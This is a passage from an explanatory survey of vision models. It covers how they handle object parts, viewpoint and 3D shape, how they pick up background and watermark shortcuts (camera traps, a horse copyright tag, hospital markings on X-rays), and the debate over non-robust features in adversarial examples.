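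However, the difference between the effects of the two restrictions may partly reflect how many connections each removes. At a distance of two steps, a patch in the middle of the picture can connect to 13 of the 256 patches, counting itself, so the restriction to neighbours removes 95% of the possible connections and its opposite only 5%. Each puzzle piece is also between four and five patches wide, so many of the lost connections lie within a single piece, where they would help the model recognise an ear or a leg rather than place it relative to the rest of the body.

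The comparisons between layers and between models are more convincing because the restriction is the same in each case. Removing all the distant connections before or after a given layer again suggested that the middle layers are the most important, in every size of DINOv2.

A further analysis works for CNNs too. Doshi and colleagues compared the features that a model produces for two pictures at each layer, using 60 pairs of each of these kinds:

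- the same pieces arranged as different animals
- different pieces showing different animals
- different pieces showing the same animal.

In EVA-CLIP's early layers, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar features. Past the middle, pictures of the same animal became more similar, and by the end, sharing pieces no longer affected similarity. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces remained the most similar throughout, and showing the same animal increased similarity only a little in the final layer.

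In a model that learned from labels or text, the last layer produces the answer, so the result there partly restates the model's score. But the same relation appeared among versions of DINOv2, which was trained without categories. The more similarly a version represented pictures of the same animal, the higher its anagram score tended to be, with a correlation of 0.94. Doshi and colleagues credit DINOv2's training method. One network sees a small crop of a photograph and has to match the output of another that sees a much larger part, so relating each part to the whole improves the match. Relating parts to the whole helps less when a network is trained only to fill in missing patches, because nearby pixels are often enough.

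### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

A network that has learned that a cat's ears go above its eyes may still recognize the cat only from the front. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), by Michael Alcorn and colleagues, tested image classifiers on computer models of familiar objects, which a program can turn and draw from any direction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the method resembles an attack. The program uses the network's weights to search for a pose that the network misclassifies, with no limit on how far it can turn the object.

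According to the paper's subtitle, strange poses easily fool networks. Photographers rarely choose such angles, so the failures may be much less common in ordinary use. This rarity is also one explanation for the failures, because a network that has seen thousands of objects upright and very few upside down has had little chance to learn what they look like from below, whatever its design.

ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, is a collection of photographs of objects with deliberately varied poses, viewpoints and backgrounds. The photographs are more realistic than computer-generated images, but when accuracy falls across the whole collection, we can't tell how much of the fall is due to viewpoint and how much to the unusual settings. Both tests also date from a time when networks like ResNet-50 were standard, so their original scores don't show how current models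 perform.

*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) examined newer models, including DINOv2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. One test used two pictures of the same object or scene taken from different positions. For a patch in one picture, the researchers found the patch in the other with the most similar features, then checked whether both showed the same physical point. Every model got worse as the change in viewpoint grew. DINOv2 did best, but even its results were very low when the positions were far apart.

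Stable Diffusion was good at matching parts of the same kind but not at tracking the same point. With a cat, this is the difference between finding an ear and finding the left ear. Finding any ear may be enough to name the animal, but a model of its three-dimensional form has to distinguish the two ears. These problems aren't specific to convolution, since DINOv2, a transformer, had them too.

### Matching one object across views

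The same project also tested how well the models represent the surfaces visible in a single picture. Researchers usually test this by training a small network, called a probe, to predict depth (the distance to each point) or surface orientation from a model's features. A successful probe shows that the features contain information about depth, but a network can have that information without a model of a solid object. Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, point out that flat cues such as shading, blur and relative size can be enough to estimate depth.

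Psychologists have long used this test. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two pictures showed the same object from different angles. People took steadily longer to answer as the angle between the views grew, as if they were turning the object in their minds. Psychologists later suggested other explanations, including some that involve no three-dimensional model.

In the version by Bonnen and colleagues, the task is to find the odd one out of three pictures. Two show the same object from different viewpoints, and the third shows another object. The benchmark has more than 2,000 of these sets, including coloured photographs of real objects, grey animals and chairs on random backgrounds, household objects without surface texture, and abstract shapes. Over 500 people completed 35,000 trials.

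To test a model, the researchers recorded its features for each picture separately. They then trained a simple classifier on other trials of the same type to judge, from the difference in features, whether pictures showed the same object or different objects. The scores are adjusted for guessing, so chance is 0% and a perfect result is 100%.

People scored 78%. The best model, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%. These scores are adjusted for guessing, which is right a third of the time with three pictures to choose from, so 44% corresponds to about 63% correct answers. The smallest DINOv2 tested has one-thirteenth as many weights as the largest and still scored 33%. CLIP models scored between 23% and 33%. Models trained by filling in missing patches did no better than guessing, and making them larger didn't help.

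Although these averages obscure it, DINOv2 came close to people on the animals, which appeared in grey against random backgrounds. It also did well on aeroplanes and on objects that were easy to tell apart, but fell to chance with familiar objects of similar form. Two animals may differ in the shape of an ear or a leg that is visible from both angles, which can make the task easier even though it looks just as three-dimensional. DINOv2 could therefore have done well on the animals by matching local parts.

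The table of results contains no CNN, but earlier work with some of the same kinds of picture tested both ResNet-50 and DINOv2, a transformer. Both models matched people when surface texture was enough and were no better than chance on other pictures, so this is another difficulty that transformers share with CNNs.

People have an advantage in this test because they can take their time. Bonnen and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second were about as accurate as vision models. People did better only when they could look from one part of an object to another. In the new test, people spent longest on the trials where the models failed. The gap may therefore depend more on how people compare details than on what they recognise at a glance.

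### Models trained on several views

A photograph labelled "cat" doesn't show what that cat looks like from behind. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested models whose training does include this kind of information. The most successful, VGGT, is a transformer built on the features of DINOv2. During training it received several pictures of the same scene and learned to predict where the camera had been and how far away each point was. Its designers did not build in any rules of geometry.

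VGGT also estimates how reliable its depth predictions are, and Bonnen and colleagues used these estimates to find the odd one out. They gave VGGT the three pictures two at a time and chose the picture whose pairs had the lowest average confidence. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 for two views of the same chair, and 0.4 and 0.5 when those views are each paired with the picture of another chair. The other chair's average is 0.45, while the two views of the first chair average 0.65 and 0.70, so the method picks the other chair. VGGT was not trained on this task.

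VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2's large version scored 28.5%, lower than its 40% in 2024 because the newer experiment compared its features directly instead of training a classifier on them. The choice of method can therefore change a model's score by more than ten points. VGGT and DINOv2 were also scored by different methods, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of over 50 points.

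The paper concludes that learning from multiple views is sufficient for human-level perception of three-dimensional shape. This conclusion should be more cautious, because in the paper's own results three other multi-view models, DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, did not reach the human level. Something else about VGGT, such as its size or its training data, must also matter.

The trials that were difficult for VGGT also tended to be difficult for people. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group of trials where VGGT's confidence was lowest, and 92.5% in the group where it was highest. They took about a second longer on trials that VGGT could solve only in its later layers than on those it solved early. But after Bonnen and colleagues allowed for confidence, the correlation between the layer at which VGGT solved a trial and people's reaction times was only 0.16. They accept that the similarity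 may come from the difficulty of the trials rather than from a shared method. Unlike people, VGGT does not move its gaze around an object.

Confidence may also be an unreliable measure of whether two views fit together. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) found that leading models for three-dimensional reconstruction can produce apparent geometric support for pictures that do not belong to one scene. This doesn't contradict VGGT's result, because a model can assign too high a confidence to all three pairs and still find the odd one out, as long as the matching pair gets the highest.

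VGGT's success is good evidence that a network can learn to relate different views of a solid object without built-in geometry, but not that ordinary classifiers do so, because their training never required it. VGGT's task also does not involve categories, so it can match two views of a tabby without having learned that a tabby and a Siamese are both cats.

### Slant from texture

Texture can indicate three-dimensional form. On a tiled floor, the tiles look smaller and flatter the further away they are, and the rate of change indicates how steeply the surface slants away from the viewer. People use this cue but make systematic errors with it. Earlier experiments found that CNNs trained without labels make several of the same errors, whereas CNNs trained with labels do not. Both groups use convolution, so it can't explain the difference.

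In 2026, researchers gave similar pictures to several families of vision-language models. Whatever the actual slant, the models mostly answered with one of a few angles, such as 0 degrees, or 25 or 45 degrees to either side. Changing the curvature of the surface or the width of the view made little difference. Including examples in the prompt did not solve the problem, and further training with the correct answers only partly solved it.

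The researchers suspect that the models may detect the slant but fail to express it as a number. That is plausible, because "45 degrees" probably appears far more often than "37 degrees" in a language model's training text. The partial success of further training doesn't show which part failed, since the training could have improved either the detection or the answers. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) has a similar ambiguity. It asks vision-language models to count the objects in a scene from two photographs, without counting any twice, and to reply with a single number. A wrong total could mean that a model failed to match the two views, or that it matched them and then miscounted. For slant, a probe trained on the image network's features, before they reach the language model, could help distinguish the two explanations.

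## Backgrounds, watermarks and other things that come with the object

Besides the animal's shape, fur and pose, a photograph shows its surroundings and sometimes marks that a photographer, camera or program added. If these appear with the same label often enough in the training images, a network can lower its error by using them. Researchers have found such shortcuts in existing datasets, which is evidence that the problem arises in practice. They have also planted cues on purpose to test what a classifier does with them, but those tests don't show how often such cues occur in ordinary datasets.

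### Animals in unfamiliar places

In a well-known example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For cows in a pasture, the service gave the label "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", though "cow" may have come sixth. A third photograph, also taken by the water, got "mammal" but not "cow". These photographs illustrate the problem but don't measure how often it occurs.

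The measurements in the same paper come from camera traps, which are heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer frames the pictures. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 categories of animal. They took a CNN pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures from ten of the sites. They then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those ten sites and at nine new ones.

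| What the network received | Error at known sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The mix of species differs from site to site, so a network that recognised a particular clump of bushes would have some evidence about the animal in the picture. Cropping halved the gap in percentage points, but the error at new sites was still more than twice the error at known ones. This suggests that the background was not the whole explanation, although a rectangular crop keeps some of it. The sites also differ in lighting and type of camera. Some errors were confusions between similar animals. In one sequence, the network labelled three cropped pictures of a bobcat "cat", with an average confidence of 0.82.

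More pictures from the same places did not solve the problem. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half or all of the cropped pictures from each site, accuracy at new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%, respectively. Detecting animals carried over to new sites better than identifying their species. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, therefore proposed using a general animal detector everywhere and retraining only the classifier, on a small set of local pictures. They also note that a new region may contain species missing from the classifier's training data, a problem that changing how it uses backgrounds could not fix.

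### The tag on the horse pictures

Backgrounds have some connection with the animal, but a classifier can also rely on marks that have none. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was following his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see their faces.

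Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 pictures in 20 categories. One was a CNN first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches over the whole picture and over several parts of it, then passes the summaries to a support-vector machine. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag at the bottom, often in the left corner. On horses, the CNN scored 81.6 out of 100 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5, so the ordinary test did not show that they worked differently.

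The difference appeared in heatmaps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues made them with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the score for "horse" and passes it back through the classifier one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

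Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to that unit. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive relevances of 7.5 and 2.5. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each. At the end, every pixel has a relevance value, and these values add up to the original score.

The most relevant pixels lay on the horse and rider for the CNN and on the tag for the Fisher vector classifier. A heatmap shows where the evidence came from but does not prove that the answer depends on it, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse but barely changed the CNN's output. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car made the Fisher vector classifier classify it as a horse.

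The classifier that relied on the tag was not a CNN. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the CNN avoided the tag partly because it had already learned useful features for animals from ImageNet. The two classifiers also learned from different editions of PASCAL VOC, so the comparison does not show that convolution protects a network from such cues.

The CNN also had a fault, which people had missed when they inspected its heatmaps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with a program that groups similar heatmaps, so that a person only has to inspect each group. One group of aeroplane pictures had high relevance along the borders. The CNN needs square pictures, so the researchers had filled the missing strips by repeating the edge pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands, which the CNN had learned to use. Filling the strips differently strongly affected its output.

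### Hospital markings in chest X-rays

CNNs have also picked up such marks in medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in a network of hospitals in Indiana.

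A CNN trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays at all, would have scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set.

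The CNN's results within each hospital suggest that it did something similar. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on NIH's, where knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients.

Zech and colleagues trained another CNN to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left and right. But on average, almost three-quarters of the regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues suggest that these regions carry traces of how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images.

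They then varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. Each of five training sets had the same number of patients from Mount Sinai and NIH and the same overall rate of pneumonia, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two places | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
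| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on the same-source test and tended to do worse elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 cases, so its individual figures are imprecise, but the pattern is the same in both directions. This pattern is stronger evidence than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could partly reflect differences in the hospitals' patients or X-ray labelling.

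### Cues that researchers planted

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It is often cited alongside these cases, but the researchers produced the fault deliberately, by choosing training pictures with snow behind the wolves and none behind the huskies. The experiment is therefore not evidence that ordinary training on wolves and huskies leads to a snow detector. Its purpose was to test whether explanations of a classifier's answers help people recognise one they should not trust. The explanations came from LIME, a method that explains a single answer by fitting a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs.

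In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) sorted photographs from Kaggle's Dogs vs. Cats contest by hand so that fur brightness became a cue to the category. Fur brightness is part of the animal, unlike a background, but it is just as irrelevant to whether the animal is a cat or a dog. One training set contained bright dogs and dark cats, and another contained dark dogs and bright cats. They left out animals that were neither bright nor dark, such as dalmatians.

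A small ResNet trained on bright dogs and dark cats correctly labelled 75.0% of a set of dark dogs and bright cats. When trained on dark dogs and bright cats instead, it scored 66.5% on bright dogs and dark cats. On the contest's ordinary test pictures, the same networks scored 92.5% and 85.2%, but the researchers had to calculate these scores using another network's answers because the correct labels were not public.

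A network that used only brightness would have misclassified nearly every picture in the reversed set. These networks classified most of them correctly, so they had also learned other cues. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the networks' earlier training on ImageNet. For this reason, *Network Randomization* (2019) repeated the set-up with a network that had no such training.

Kim and colleagues also trained a version of the network to hide colour. They trained a second network to predict the colours from the first one's features, and trained the first to make that prediction harder. Accuracy on the reversed sets rose to 90.3% and 87.3%. The biased pictures therefore contained enough other information to separate cats from dogs, but ordinary training had made less use of it because brightness also worked.

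### Swapping foregrounds and backgrounds

To measure how much networks use backgrounds in an ordinary collection, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, took ImageNet photographs apart. They grouped many of its categories into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They then made seven altered versions of the pictures:

- Three versions remove the object. One covers it with a black rectangle, one fills the rectangle with repeated strips of background, and one blacks out only the object itself, following its outline.
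- One version keeps the object and makes everything else black.
- Three versions paste the object onto the background of another picture. That picture comes from the same category, from a category chosen at random, or from the next category on the list.

The most informative comparison is between images with a background pasted from the same category and images with one pasted from a random category. Both kinds are cut and pasted, so rough edges cannot explain the difference between them. These are the results for ResNet-50, trained either on all of ImageNet or only to sort pictures into the nine groups. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

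| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object replaced with strips of background | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from the same category | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random category | 76.3% | 75.6% |

Without the right kind of background, the ImageNet network's accuracy fell by 6.0 percentage points and the other network's by 14.3. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why the ImageNet network depended less on backgrounds. When they trained networks on more finely divided categories, the drop shrank by only 2.3 points, although learning to separate 116 breeds of dog photographed against similar backgrounds might be expected to make a network rely less on the background. Adding training pictures made almost no difference.

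Networks trained only on backgrounds were right about 40% to 50% of the time, both on other pictures without objects and on unaltered photographs. Some of this accuracy may come from traces of the object. Cutting out a rectangle reveals the object's size, and cutting along the outline leaves a hole in the shape of the animal. A network trained only on objects against a black background scored about 23% on pictures without objects, apparently by using such traces. That is well below 40%, so backgrounds alone carry a good deal of information about the category.

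Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made a network name the background's category instead. This is a worst-case figure, because one misleading background among many was enough for an object to count. The most misleading insect background made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. Networks also classified about 35% of pictures correctly with the original background but incorrectly with a random one. Xiao and colleagues say the networks needed the background for these pictures, which is too strong, because the count includes pictures where the new background misled the network or cutting out the object damaged it.

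More accurate networks did better on every kind of altered picture, including those without objects, so they were better at using backgrounds. But they improved faster on pictures with the wrong background. Among the networks trained on the nine groups, a random background lowered accuracy by 22.0 points for the least accurate and 13.0 for the most accurate. The more accurate networks learned more from backgrounds, but the background overrode the object less often. This description is more exact than the one in the paper's abstract, which says that more accurate models depend on backgrounds less.

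Training on objects with random backgrounds nearly removed the networks' dependence on the background. It raised accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on unaltered photographs, where the background helps.

### Whether larger collections removed the problem

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, which may have shown most animals in most places. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on Waterbirds, a collection of images made by pasting birds onto pictures of water or land.

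| Bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Nobody had deliberately put this link in CLIP's training data, so CLIP must have learned it from ordinary pictures and captions. CLIP still named most birds correctly when they were on the wrong background.

Pasted birds look artificial. In 2024 Wang and colleagues released CounterAnimal, which instead uses natural photographs of animals in common and uncommon settings. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested many CLIP models on it and found that every one was more than five percentage points less accurate in the uncommon settings. For two of the models, the gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed when the paper isolated the animal from its background before classification. The background therefore cannot be the only cause of those gaps.

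*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the gap mainly to the angle and size of the animals and to confusion between similar species. This is plausible, because an animal in an unusual place may also be further away or partly turned. ObjectNet varies pose and background together, which also makes their effects hard to separate. Natural photographs avoid the artefacts of cutting and pasting, but they lack the control that made Xiao's comparison clear.

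CLIP also relies on background cues in some categories. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise to the part of the background that had helped a network recognise loggerhead turtles. Accuracy on these pictures fell by 74 points for ResNet-50, 54 for CLIP and 31 for an ordinary vision transformer. This is only one example category, so it is weak evidence about which design is better overall. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on ImageNet pictures with and without each category's typical accompanying cues. The models tended to lose accuracy in the same categories, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, which suggests that the photographs are a common cause. Training a new final layer on ImageNet also made CLIP noticeably less robust, even though the rest of the network stayed the same.

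Larger models seem to help. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was misled by visual cues less often than simple classifiers trained on labels, and that larger versions of CLIP did better still. But CLIP did worse when a category name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the picture contained writing. Learning from captions seems to have replaced some shortcuts with others.

Vision-language models still make errors of this kind. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started from questions about real photographs that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and kept those where both people and tests with generated pictures pointed to a misleading cue. The resulting set has 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 kinds of cue, and the best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. The score is low partly because of how the questions were chosen, so it does not mean that such cues mislead these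 models most of the time in ordinary use, and newer models may do better. Further training on generated examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on kinds of cue absent from the training.

### When context is good evidence

Using the background is not always a mistake. Xiao and colleagues note that people use it too, and it may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. They suspect that networks depend on it more than people do, since people can recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures. However, they did not test people on the altered pictures.

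Probability theory gives a standard for how much the background should count. If the background has no further connection with the animal's appearance once the category is known, then

odds of cat to dog = odds from the animal alone × (share of cat pictures with this background / share of dog pictures with this background)

Suppose lawns are three times as common in pictures of dogs as in pictures of cats. If the animal is a dark blur that is equally likely to be either, a lawn should raise the probability of "dog" from 50% to 75%. If the animal is clearly a cat, with odds of 99 to 1, the lawn should lower the odds only to 33 to 1, or a 97% probability of "cat". It is therefore reasonable for a network to classify a blurred animal by the lawn, but a mistake for it to call a clearly visible cat a dog because of the lawn.

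The calculation also requires the proportions to stay the same. The link between hospital and pneumonia was real at Mount Sinai and NIH, so using it there was statistically sound, but it had no value in Indiana. With camera traps, knowing which species live at a site helps in sorting thousands of routine pictures but makes it harder for biologists to detect a species that turns up somewhere new.

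Some cues are reliable everywhere and still defeat the purpose of the classifier. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube, do well on X-rays from any hospital, and miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A network could also learn that X-rays from portable scanners are more likely to show pneumonia. That may be true at many hospitals, but they use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to leave the ward, and doctors already know who those patients are.

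## Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Networks can classify photographs using patterns too faint for people to notice, as well as features that people can see once somebody points them out, such as fur, a lawn or a copyright tag. The best-known evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019).

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed very slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although people still see the same object. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes often alter patterns that predict the category in ordinary photographs. Many researchers had regarded the errors as accidents, caused by too little training data or by the huge number of possible images.

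### Training on dogs labelled "cat"

One of their two collections was CIFAR-10, which has small photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories. With a photograph of a dog, the experiment works as follows:

1. The researchers train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the correctly labelled photographs.
2. They pick a new category for the dog, in this case "cat".
3. They use backpropagation again, but adjust the pixels instead of the weights, in the direction that lowers the error for "cat". They repeat this 100 times, aiming for a picture that the network classifies as a cat.
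4. They label the altered dog "cat", and treat every other training photograph in the same way.
5. They train a new network, starting from random weights, on the altered pictures alone.
6. They test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

Each colour value in a picture runs from 0 to 1, and the total change to the picture (the square root of the summed squares of the changes) can be at most 0.5. If that change is spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, each value shifts by less than 1% of its range. People still see a dog, so the label looks like a mistake.

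Ilyas and colleagues chose the new categories in two ways. In the random scheme, each photograph gets a category at random. The altered dogs get all ten labels about equally often, so the visible animal barely helps predict the label. In the fixed scheme, each photograph gets the category after its own on the list, so in CIFAR-10 all the dogs become "frog" and all the cats "deer". The visible animal then predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that learned this rule would label unaltered photographs of dogs "frog".

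The second collection, Restricted ImageNet, has nine groups of animals, including cats and dogs. The table shows how often the new networks classified ordinary test photographs correctly.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random scheme | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

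Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet column is harder to judge because dogs account for 118 of the 203 categories in the nine groups, so a program that always answered "dog" could score about 58%. However, a network would not learn to do that from either set of altered pictures.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any calculation that turns a picture x into a number f(x), whether or not a network has learned it. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories, let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

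average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the most harmful change δ that the rules allow:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test, even with γ set to 0. Suppose y × f(x) averages 0.2, and an allowed change to any picture can lower its value by 0.5. The feature helps with ordinary photographs, but an attacker can bring the average down to −0.3, which makes the feature point to the wrong animal.

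Ordinary training rewards a feature for being useful, whether or not it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this in a simple case where the measurements for each category follow a bell curve. If the measurements are independent, the best classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance. Suppose one measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a variance of 1. Another averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its variance is 0.01. The two separate the animals equally well, but their weights are 1 and 10. An average cat scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Lowering the second measurement by 0.2 brings the score to zero, while the first would have to fall by 2. If a faint pattern varies little from picture to picture, it can therefore be as informative as an obvious one and much easier to reverse.

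### Evidence that the patterns carry information

The test photographs were unaltered, so the new network could do well on them only if the patterns it learned from the altered pictures also predict the correct category in ordinary photographs. If the changes had exploited only accidental faults in the first network, learning from them would not have helped.

The fixed scheme gives the clearest evidence, because learning from the visible animals should have pushed accuracy below chance. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the true label for 43.7% of the test photographs and the next label in the list for 16.2%, so it followed the faint patterns more often than the visible animal. It also scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the network from the random scheme scored 55%.

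As a control, Ilyas and colleagues altered the pictures using an adversarially trained network, which has learned to resist such changes. A network trained on these pictures under the fixed scheme gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the true label only 5.8%. Without the faint patterns, it learned to match the animal or object people see in each picture to the shifted label.

Networks of different designs can also learn these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-scheme pictures made with ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also the ones most often fooled by ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained in the ordinary way. This suggests that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks have learned similar non-robust features.

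In another experiment, they rebuilt the training set. To make each image of a dog, for example, they started from an unrelated photograph, adjusted it until a network's last features matched those for a dog, and labelled the result "dog". They did this once with an ordinary network and once with an adversarially trained one. In the last column of the table below, the attacker can change each image by a total of up to 0.25.

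| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary test photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% |
| Pictures rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% |

The network in the last row was trained in the ordinary way, so the choice of pictures alone made it much harder to fool. This is evidence that the weakness does not come entirely from the network's design or training method.

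### Objections and replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims and published the results in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently repeated the relabelling experiment, and no attempt at replication failed. The researchers disagreed about how to interpret the findings.

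Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary visible features. For example, suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an allowed change can move it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them at first, but raising it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowering it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog" creates a slight link. Goh trained a simple classifier on the random-scheme pictures using only robust features. It scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10, so visible features could explain part of the random-scheme result. Goh compares this score with an accuracy of 88%, but that matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.

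The same classifier scored only 6.8% with the fixed scheme, which is below chance. In that scheme, the feature value of a dog relabelled "cat" changes from −1 to −0.9, so it still indicates "dog" and the classifier learns the wrong rule. The 43.7% from the fixed scheme is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher figure from the random scheme.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the photographs are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of CIFAR-10's test photographs correctly. He then had it label the 50,000 training photographs and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these photographs, with their wrong labels, classified 49.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. Wallace considers both this experiment and the earlier one with altered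 photographs to be forms of distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers.

The original team replied in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on that label can learn the link between green backgrounds and frogs, which often holds. They accept that their own experiment passes on features in a similar way, but argue that it could not work unless those features were useful. This is a good reply, but Wallace's result shows that success with mislabelled pictures does not prove that the useful patterns are invisible, since people can easily see a green background. The fixed scheme gives stronger evidence that they are, because its visible animals pointed to the wrong answers.

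Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. When altering a dog image so that one network would classify it as a cat, he also lowered the error for "dog" in ten other networks. This favours changes that fool only the first network. The table compares these changes with standard ones. Both sets used the fixed scheme and changed no colour value by more than about 3% of its range.

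| Result | Standard changes | Nakkiran's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the network they were made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fooled a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| True labels given after training on the altered pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Shifted labels given after training on the altered pictures | 40.4% | 75.9% |

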